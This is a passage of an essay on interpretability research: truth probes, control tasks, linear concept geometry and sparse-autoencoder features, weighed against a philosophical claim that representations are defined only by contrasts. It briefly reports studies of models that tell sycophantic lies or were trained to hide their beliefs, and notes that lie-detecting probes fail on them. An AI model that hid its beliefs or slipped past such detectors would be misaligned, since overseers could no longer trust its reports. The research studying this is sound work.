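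The early probes thus failed because the training statements left two possibilities open. Adding negated statements rules out one of them, much as adding cars to a comparison of cats and dogs does. This is a reason not to treat the first direction that separates two classes as the model's representation of truth, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks one.

### Transfer to other domains and conversations

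Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested truth probes on much more varied material. According to Poulis and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found strong transfer across simple logical transformations of statements and weaker transfer to general knowledge questions. Poulis and colleagues' own results suggest that difficulty partly explains the weaker transfer. A probe trained on whether two listed cities were in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, where the model had to count. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them, so the information was available in another direction. For simple facts, adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one.

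In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, which were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, where a true statement counted as a lie because it went against the instruction.

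A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues concluded that the model has both general and specific truth directions, and that training on one domain finds a mixture of the two. The early direction (2, 4) in the polarity example was such a mixture, combining a general part with one that worked only for statements without negations.

A probe trained jointly on several domains can succeed in all of them even if the model has no general representation of truth. Suppose truth moves the activation vector along the first axis for logic, the second for geography and the third for fiction. These three directions are at right angles, yet the direction (1, 1, 1) separates true from false in all three domains. A probe trained only on logic and geography, with the direction (1, 1, 0), would fail on fiction. Transfer to a domain absent from training is therefore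 a better test, and the probes for the five kinds of truth passed it.

A direction that transfers well may still change meaning during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers first found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. To make it robust, they included examples in which the prompt declared an "opposite day" and the model had to give wrong answers.

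The researchers then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. Answers to general science questions mostly stayed on the same side of the boundary, but answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences) switched sides. In a scripted argument between two chatbots, the answers moved back and forth as the model switched roles. Science fiction stories had much less effect. The researchers think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. If so, the probe measured something closer to the right answer for that role than to truth.

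*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested probes and other lie detectors on 31 open models that prompts had induced to lie, and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models. The probes did much worse on 13 models specially trained to hide their beliefs. A contrast between honest answers and prompted lies does not seem to cover every way a model can say something that conflicts with its internal information.

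### Adding a third class

Some statements also belong in neither the "true" nor the "false" class. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model could not have learned to be true or false. Across 16 open models, probes built from true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false, even though the probes had a way to leave a statement undecided.

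Next, they trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else and another to separate false statements from everything else. They expected the two probes' directions to be exact opposites if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line. The directions were not exact opposites, so the researchers concluded that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

This conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because the two probes contrasted their classes with different sets of statements. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and undecidable ones at (0, 2). Truth and falsehood are then symmetrical. But subtracting the average of the other two classes gives (1.5, −1) for true and (−1.5, −1) for false, and these directions are about 113 degrees apart instead of 180. The result is good evidence that statements about invented things don't simply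 lie between true and false ones, but weaker evidence about how truth and falsehood relate to each other.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, without the model having organised its activations around the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check for this. They trained probes to label the parts of speech of words from the activations of ELMo, a language model that did not use the transformer design. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. There was no grammatical pattern to find, so a probe could only do well by memorising the label for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as

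selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% of the parts of speech right, but also 92.8% of the random labels. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised an objection to this measure. Even with random labels, a probe may succeed on the control task partly because the representation makes it easy to recognise individual words and look up their labels. A low selectivity score could then reflect the representation as well as the probe.

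Newer control tasks test for a specific alternative explanation of a probe's performance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying from earlier positions succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, so that position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. All 50 main probes still did better on the real labels, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

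The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property in question. This goes too far if another property has the same labels in the data. For example, a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect the word "not". It could still easily pass a control task with random labels, because negation is present in the activations, so passing would show only that the probe had found something in the model.

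### Information that is present and information the model uses

Information can also be present in an activation vector without affecting what the model does. In the earlier example of three tokens whose unembedding vectors all had the same first number, the first number of the activation vector had no effect on the predictions, but a probe could still read it perfectly.

Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock predictions are always wrong. His nephew can make accurate forecasts by reversing them. These forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys stocks. A probe might likewise extract something from the activations that the model itself never extracts.

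Researchers can tie a probe more closely to the model by using the model's own answers to define the classes. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did this for validity (whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises) and plausibility (whether the conclusion is true in the real world). In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the difference-in-means directions for these two properties had an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64. The validity direction was much less similar to directions for two unrelated contrasts.

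This overlap matched a mistake in the models' behaviour. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified 98% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions but only 67.5% of those with plausible conclusions. The match is evidence that the overlap is a property of the model and not only a result of the choice of examples.

Probes can detect correlations that the network doesn't use, as Munigety (2026) warns in *From Correlation to Cause*, so a correlation between a direction and an answer doesn't show that the direction helped to produce the answer. Testing whether the network uses a direction requires an intervention. When Ying and colleagues changed the activations of a smaller Llama model, most of their domain-specific truth directions slightly improved its preference for correct answers, but the general direction slightly worsened it. The direction that best detects truth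 across domains may therefore not be one that the model uses.

### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe is evidence that, at a certain layer and for texts like those in the test, the model's activation vectors differ between texts with the property and texts from the contrast class the researchers chose. A good control task makes it less likely that the probe succeeded only through its own capacity to learn the task. The result still doesn't show which of several coinciding properties the difference represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. A probe trained on cats and cars can't distinguish these possibilities, because the comparison doesn't include dogs or toy cats.

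An opponent of the differential claim can reply that researchers can test more than one contrast. If the same direction separates cats from dogs, and also from cars, toy cats and many other things that were not in the training data, it is hard to see it as merely the difference between cats and dogs. Each new contrast class rules out some rival properties, so a direction that separates cats from many classes is better evidence of a stable feature for cats. Transfer among the five kinds of truth is evidence of this sort, although the failures on sycophantic lies and in long conversations show that the feature was not simply truth.

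Wide transfer would count against the idea that a direction represents only one particular contrast, but it would not establish positive content, because the direction's content could still depend on contrasts in general. A holist would also expect a stable direction for cats if the relations between cats and everything else were stable.

A probe's failure to transfer does not establish the differential claim either. When researchers replace dogs with cars in the contrast class, the probe's direction changes from (0, 2) to (4, 0), but the model's vector for cat stays at (2, 2). The model's other representations also stay the same, so the experiment does not test whether the content of the cat vector depends on them.

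## Whether a concept without an opposite has its own vector

The direction that a probe finds for cats depends on whether cats are compared with dogs or with cars. Some concepts, such as male and female, have a natural opposite to compare with, but being an animal does not. If a concept without an opposite has a vector that doesn't depend on any particular comparison, the claim that representations are defined only by differences becomes harder to defend.

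### Concepts defined by pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, started with concepts that do have opposites. They define such a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The concept has a linear representation if the unembedding vectors of all the pairs differ in the same direction. If γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the word y, there must be a direction v such that

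γ(queen) − γ(king) = αv

for some positive number α, and likewise for every other pair. The number α can vary from pair to pair, so v has no particular length. Adding the same vector to all the unembedding vectors doesn't affect v either. A concept defined in this way is a direction with no length and no zero point, whatever the model is like. The definition therefore can't be evidence that the model represents gender only as a contrast.

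They proved that the same direction works as a probe. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are proportional to the dot product of v and the final activation vector. Adding a related vector to the activation raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting the odds of "King" over "king". In LLaMA-2 7B, the word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts lined up with their concept's direction much better than random word pairs did, the exception being the relation between a thing and its parts. After the words "Long live the", a large enough step in the female direction made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

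Defining concepts by word pairs has limits. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept like truthfulness has no specific word pair, and that one pair can fit several concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in their first letter as well as in gender.

### The causal inner product

Two models can make the same predictions even when the angles between their vectors differ, so the ordinary angle between two concept directions may mean nothing. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore measured angles with a causal inner product, which puts any two causally separable concepts at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four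 combinations.

To find one, they assumed that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) describes how the unembedding vectors vary across the whole vocabulary. Using the formula amounts to whitening the space, which means stretching and skewing it until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Suppose that "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The step from male to female is (1, 0) and the step from English to French is (1, 1), so the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees. Whitening turns this parallelogram into a square, and the two steps become perpendicular.

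Under the measure the researchers chose, the angle between two concepts depends on how all the other words are arranged. A holist might welcome this, but the researchers didn't show that the model uses the same measure. Their requirement also leaves one scale free for every dimension of the space. They had no principle for setting these scales, so they made the simplest choice.

### A vector for "animal"

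Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended this work to attributes that a word either has or lacks. They require that adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation vector makes an animal word more likely to come next without changing anything else, including the relative odds of different animal words. A vector that also raised the odds of "dog" over "cat" would be partly a vector for dogs.

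This requirement is enough to give the concept a magnitude. Let ℓ be the animal direction, with a length of 1, and let g(y) be the whitened unembedding vector of the word y. Adding ℓ to the activation changes the log odds of "dog" over "cat" by ℓ · (g(dog) − g(cat)). This must be zero, so "dog" and "cat" have the same dot product with ℓ, and so does every other animal word. By the same reasoning, all the words that aren't about animals, such as "sandwich" and "France", share a single value. The value for animals must be higher, because adding ℓ has to make them more likely. Therefore

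ℓ · g(y) = a + b if y is an animal word, and a if it is not,

where b is greater than zero. If a is 4 and b is 3, "dog" and "cat" both score 7, while "sandwich" and "France" both score 4. Moving the origin of the unembedding vectors changes a but not b, and softmax ignores the move. Park and colleagues choose the origin that makes a equal to zero, so that animals score 3 and everything else scores 0. They then give the animal vector a length of b.

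Once the lengths of concept vectors are fixed, it makes sense to add and subtract them. The vector for "bird" minus the vector for "mammal" gives the contrast between mammals and birds. This contrast is derived from two separate vectors, whereas the original definition started from contrasts.

In this ideal case, the choice of contrast class doesn't matter. The gap between animals and cars is 3, and so is the gap between animals and sandwiches. Unlike in Saussure's example of *sheep* and *mutton*, deleting every word for a car from the vocabulary would not change the gap between animals and sandwiches. However, the theorem only describes what follows if a perfect animal vector exists, and Park and colleagues expect the scores in a real model to scatter around the two values.

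The animal vector still depends on a contrast between animal words and other words. If the vocabulary consisted only of animal words, adding the vector would raise every score by the same amount, and the predictions would stay the same. The theorem also doesn't distinguish the presence of an attribute from its absence, since the vector −ℓ meets all the requirements for the attribute "not an animal", with the same gap of 3.

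### Where zero lies

The length b is the score of a member minus the score of a non-member, so it doesn't depend on the origin. The origin determines only which words score zero. For one attribute, many origins give non-members a score of zero. If there are as many attributes as dimensions and their directions are linearly independent, exactly one origin does this for all of them at once. A word that had none of these attributes would lie at that point.

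Which words score zero therefore depends on the list of attributes. If "not an animal" replaced "animal" on the list, animals would score zero along that direction and all other words would score 3. In this theory, "absent" means having the score shared by all words outside the category, which is a contrast with everything else.

In their experiments, Park and colleagues used the average of all the unembedding vectors as the origin. This is a good approximation for rare attributes. If 1% of the vocabulary has an attribute and those words score 3 higher than the rest, the average score is only 0.03 above the score of the words without it. But if half of the vocabulary had the attribute, words with it would score 1.5 and words without it −1.5, so zero would no longer mean that the attribute was absent.

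The choice of zero also affects claims about how much of a feature is present. Suppose that, measured from the average text, a glowing review scores 8 on a sentiment direction, a mildly positive review scores 4, a plain product description scores 2, and an angry review scores −4. The table shows the scores of the two positive reviews measured from different zero points.

| Zero point | Glowing review | Mild review | Mild as a share of glowing |
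|---|---|---|---|
| Average text | 8 | 4 | One half |
| Product description | 6 | 2 | One third |
| Angry review | 12 | 8 | Two thirds |

The reviews are 4 apart in every row, but the mild review is half as positive as the glowing one only if the average text is the zero point. An instruction to halve the glowing review's sentiment is also ambiguous, because it would move the review to 4, 5 or 2 on the original scale, depending on the zero point.

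Comparing the lengths of vectors for different concepts also requires choosing a scale for the space. As Yao and colleagues note, lengths have a fixed meaning only if the scale is fixed, and the causal inner product leaves it open. The animal vector therefore does not have positive content in the position sense, because its length is a gap between two groups of words and the zero point is a convention.

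### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so that "dog" falls under mammal, which falls under animal. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

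To estimate a concept's vector, they looked for a direction in which the concept's words all have nearly the same score, far from zero. The formula is

u = Cov(g_w)⁻¹ E(g_w), rescaled to length 1,

where E(g_w) is the average vector of the concept's words and Cov(g_w) describes how those words vary. Since there were far fewer words than dimensions, they used a stabilised estimate of the covariance. The vector is u multiplied by the average score of the concept's words along u. Because the origin is the average of the vocabulary, E(g_w) is really a difference in means, with the whole vocabulary as the contrast class.

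The researchers estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts that scores divided by the expected value will be close to 1 for these new words and close to 0 for random words. This was true of most concepts. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the new words' scores also fell to about 0. The results were similar for verbs and for the larger LLaMA-3-8B. This is good evidence that words of one kind share a component, including words that weren't used to estimate it.

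The next test was whether changing one concept leaves others unchanged. Adding the vector for the contrast from plant to animal raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation of that change was 1.22, enough to multiply or divide the odds between two words by more than three. The vector therefore barely changed the balance between reptiles and mammals as groups, but it did change the balance between individual words.

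### Hierarchy as right angles

If the animal vector doesn't affect which animal is more likely, it should be perpendicular to whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals. Park and colleagues proved that it is perpendicular to the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal". For example, animal might be (2, 0), mammal (2, 1.5) and bird (2, −1). Mammals and birds share the first number, which makes them animals, and differ in the second. A category with several members corresponds to a polytope, a solid shape with one vertex for each member. Four members, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, normally form a tetrahedron.

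In Gemma, the cosine similarity between a parent concept and the step from parent to child was close to zero, as predicted. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported the same geometry where it should not occur, in categories made of random words and even in unembedding vectors from an untrained model. Random vectors with 2,048 numbers are nearly perpendicular anyway, with cosine similarities typically within about 0.02 of zero, and whitening makes this even more likely. Random points in so many dimensions also almost always form polytopes, so the polytopes are weak evidence of anything the model has learned.

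The post also reported that joy and sadness looked perpendicular, although they are opposites. Park replied that this plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. With one, the cosine similarity between the two emotions was 0.22. A positive value makes sense if each emotion is contrasted with the whole vocabulary, because joy and sadness are both emotions and most words are not. Their opposition lies in the difference between their two vectors.

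Park accepted that the first version of the paper had too few controls, and the team added several. One replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, which moved the cosine similarity far from zero. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this control is largely trivial. If mammal is (1, 0) and an unrelated concept is (0, 1), the step from the unrelated concept to mammal is (1, −1), and its cosine similarity with the unrelated concept is −0.71. Any two unrelated vectors of similar length would give a similar result.

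The right angles remained even after the vectors were shuffled among the words, because the words for a child concept are also among the words for its parent. Suppose two words lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the child concept contains only the first word and the parent contains both, the parent's average is (0.5, 0.5). The step from there to the child is (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to the parent's average even though the two words are unrelated.

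The researchers removed this effect by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that a child's sample included words missing from its parent's. The real vectors stayed close to perpendicular, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine similarity of about −0.2. This control is the best evidence that the right angles reflect what the words have in common. The right angles still depend on the causal inner product, since they disappeared when the researchers measured ordinary angles without whitening.

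### Concepts as sets of attributes

Xiong (2026) objects in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* that this approach treats a concept as a set of words and leaves out the attributes those words share. Xiong says a word has an attribute if its dot product with the attribute's direction is above a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Birds might be the things that can fly, have feathers and lay eggs. Adding "can hunt" narrows the region to birds of prey, so a more specific concept lies inside a more general one. Xiong tested this in five areas of WordNet, using attributes that GPT-4o had listed and applied to each word.

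This looks closer to positive content, because it builds a bird from features rather than from contrasts with mammals and fish. But each threshold is a boundary between having an attribute and lacking it, so the question of zero returns. Xiong shows that shifting the origin can sometimes set all the thresholds to zero at once. If flying requires a score of 2 on the first axis and feathers require 1 on the second, moving the origin to (2, 1) makes both thresholds zero. A third attribute along (1, 1) with a threshold of 5 would still have a threshold of 2 after the move, because the new origin scores only 3 in that direction. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions may therefore have no single point at which all of them change from absent to present.

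### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Park and colleagues' theory covers only the last activation vector and the unembedding vectors, and only concepts that single tokens can express. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied earlier layers and longer names, such as "Babe Ruth". For each level of a hierarchy, they approximated the model's computation with a linear map from a child to its parent, for example from Osaka to Japan. They ran the map backwards from "Japan" and got a direction typical of things that are part of Japan.

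The researchers tested the directions on branches of the hierarchy that they had not used to build the maps. For instance, they tested maps built from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania on places in Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 52% of the time for research topics and 93% of the time for organisations. The researchers also subtracted one parent's direction and added another's, for example to move a place from India to Japan. The new parent became more likely than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject.

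These results extend linear hierarchies beyond the last layer, but they provide little evidence on whether a parent concept has a vector of its own. Both tests compare parents with each other, since the first looks for the best match among several parents and the second replaces one parent with another. Sakata and colleagues also rescaled every direction to length 1, which removes the magnitude that the last-layer theory was meant to supply.

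### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Hierarchical geometry may have a simpler source than the requirement that concepts change independently. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derived it from how often words appear near each other. For words i and j, they used the measure

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_i and P_j are the words' frequencies and P_ij is how often they occur together. If the frequencies are 0.01 and 0.02, chance predicts 0.0002. If the words actually occur together with a frequency of 0.0006, M is 1. A value of zero means that they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts.

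On average, M fell steeply with the distance between two words in WordNet. Nava and Wyart's fitted curve gives about 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two steps and 0.05 for three. They proved that Word2Vec vectors built from such a pattern separate broad categories first and finer ones later. Among organisms, plants separate from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma's unembedding vectors had much the same structure.

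Nava and Wyart then repeated the test for right angles on vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone, without a language model. The step from parent to child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, but not exactly, even with no noise in the data. They conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but did not arise because it is useful. Their proof applies to Word2Vec, and no one has yet extended it to transformer training.

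A defender of the differential claim could cite this as a case where relations between words produce the whole arrangement, including its zero point. Zero stands for statistical independence, so it is not arbitrary, but it describes pairs of words, not single words. This supports the second premise of the argument for the differential claim, at least for the shape of the arrangement.

Saussure, however, had a different relation in mind from co-occurrence. "Owl" and "bird" get a high score because writers use them together, whereas "sheep" and "mutton" limit each other because a speaker must choose between them. An atomist can again point to the world the texts describe, where owls are birds. The way a representation arises also doesn't determine what it represents. A child may learn "owl" by being told how owls differ from ducks, and later recognise an owl without thinking of ducks. The statistical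 origin of the hierarchy therefore doesn't settle whether representations have content of their own or are defined only by differences.

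## Features that switch on and off

Every method described so far starts from a comparison that a researcher chose, such as true statements against false ones, or animal words against the rest of the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions from a huge number of unlabelled activation vectors, and people can recognise what many of the directions stand for. Its features are therefore the strongest challenge to the premise that interpretability tools recover only contrasts. But the features in a dictionary also depend on one another, and sometimes one feature covers only what the others don't.

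### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The vectors d₁ to dₙ are the directions in the dictionary, one for each feature. The number fᵢ is the activation of feature i, or how strongly that feature is present, and b is a starting vector that stays the same for all texts. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the activations from x:

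fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights and cᵢ is a learned constant. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a feature can be absent or present to some degree, but never negative. For example, with weights (1, 0) and a constant of −0.2, the vector (1, 0.5) gives an activation of 0.8, while (0.1, 0.5) gives −0.1, which becomes zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to get a rebuilt vector, x̂.

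Training minimises a loss with two parts, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖).

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total activation, weighted by λ. Because of the penalty, the autoencoder leaves most features at zero for any given text.

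Bricken's and Templeton's teams worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The earlier study covered a single-layer transformer. The later study covered the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024 since replaced by newer ones. That study used dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

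The resulting features look like positive terms, each with content of its own. Each feature has a zero point at which it is off, can be active regardless of the other features, and gets its name from the texts that activate it most. Identifying a feature for cats doesn't require choosing a contrast class such as dogs or cars.

However, a feature's zero is less absolute than it looks, because it is a threshold that the autoencoder learned from the whole collection of texts, not the zero point of the activation space. As with probes, adding the same vector to every activation would make no difference, because the autoencoder could adjust b and the constants cᵢ to compensate.

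Whether features switch on independently also depends on the autoencoder's design. With ReLU, the encoder computes each activation separately, although it learned all the weights together. Many newer autoencoders use TopK, which keeps only the k highest activations and sets the rest to zero. A feature that scores 2 in two texts could then be on in the first and off in the second, just because more of the other features scored above 2 in the second.

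### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature from this research comes from the largest of the three Claude dictionaries, and its strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on activations from text.

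To measure how specific the feature was, they asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The scale ran from 0, for a text unrelated to the feature's description, to 3, for a text the description cleanly identified. The feature activated strongly on texts that matched the description very well. It also activated more weakly on texts about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and monuments elsewhere.

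The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is usually active when the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. This can be true even if the strongest activations are about the bridge, as long as weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones. Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations affect the model most. They suggest that the weak ones may come from uncertainty in the model, interference between overlapping directions, or flaws in the autoencoder, among other causes. They had no rigorous measure of how often the feature stays off when a text is about the bridge.

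They then clamped the feature, holding its activation at ten times its highest natural value while the model ran. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally explained that it was an AI model and had none. With the feature clamped, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's summary of the research. The company let the public use the altered model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge, and it would write a love story about a car that longed to cross it on a foggy day.

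The researchers had named the feature using only inputs that activated it, so its effect in unrelated conversations was a separate test of the name. The effect matched the name, although such an extreme setting is better evidence of what the direction can do than of what it normally does.

Another feature, from the smallest dictionary, complicates the idea that features have a natural zero. It responded to errors in computer code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the mistake. The autoencoder never assigns negative activations, yet a negative setting had an effect that made sense.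 The direction may have a meaningful opposite, or the negative setting may have cancelled traces of the error that other features carried.

In the dictionary, the features closest in direction to the Golden Gate feature include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park by the bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and one for the Isle of Skye is further still. A holist can cite this arrangement, but we would also expect it if each feature had its own content and similar contents had similar directions.

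### Splitting, absorption and composition

Dictionaries of different sizes divide up the same activations differently. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts, which is called feature composition. Suppose blue is the direction (1, 0), square is (0, 1), and the vector for a text about a blue square is (1, 1). With one feature for blue and one for square, the autoencoder needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature for blue squares, with the direction (0.71, 0.71), needs an activation of only 1.41. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the single feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025)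 describes how this could affect a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination.

The fault that matters most for the differential claim is feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, "Lily" had a separate feature and the corresponding feature for female words no longer responded to it, so the names that feature covered were in effect women's names except "Lily".

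Saussure made a very similar point about the French verbs for fearing when he said that if *redouter* did not exist, its content would go to its neighbours. Likewise, without the feature for "Lily", the general feature would cover that name too. If the model's own representations worked like this, that would be strong evidence that their relations to one another determine what each one represents.

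But an earlier study suggests that the exclusion comes from the dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) coined the term "absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and tested for it using the first letters of words. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was not active on the word "short". A linear probe still found the first letter in the activation vector for "short", and the model could spell the word.

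The information had moved to another feature in the dictionary, one for the word "short". That feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the figure for the general feature. But the "short" feature was about five times as active as the general one, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature did. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

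Chanin and colleagues also reproduced absorption with artificial data whose true features they knew. They built vectors from four perpendicular directions, with one feature occurring only when another did. The autoencoder learned the correct direction for the more general feature but did not activate it when the specific one was present. Instead, it added the general direction to the specific feature's direction. The sparsity penalty had produced an activation rule in the encoder that excluded these cases, even though the general feature was fully present in the data each time.

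### A nested dictionary

If absorption comes from the training objective, a different objective should reduce it. Bussmann and colleagues designed one for what they call a Matryoshka autoencoder, after the Russian nesting dolls. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, they required the first 2,048 features to rebuild the activation vectors as well as they could alone, and then the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all of them. Apart from a minor term that helps to revive dead features, the loss is the sum

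‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²,

where x̂₂₀₄₈ is the vector rebuilt from the first 2,048 features only. These early features can't leave "Lily" to a specialised feature later in the list, because they also have to rebuild texts about Lily without it. The table compares this design with a standard one on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features per token.

| | Standard | Matryoshka |
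|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance captured by the rebuilt vectors | 72% | 70% |

In the children's story model, a Matryoshka dictionary had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a feature for female words that had no exceptions. Both dictionaries were trained on the same model, so the exception for "Lily" was not a property of the model. However, the nested design favors general features, so finding them does not prove that the model has them. The first-letter results are more convincing because they agree with a separately trained probe.

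### Whether there is one correct dictionary

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. Leask and colleagues tested the stronger claim that autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, each with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

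Stitching inserts features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Even a dictionary of 34 million features was incomplete for Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

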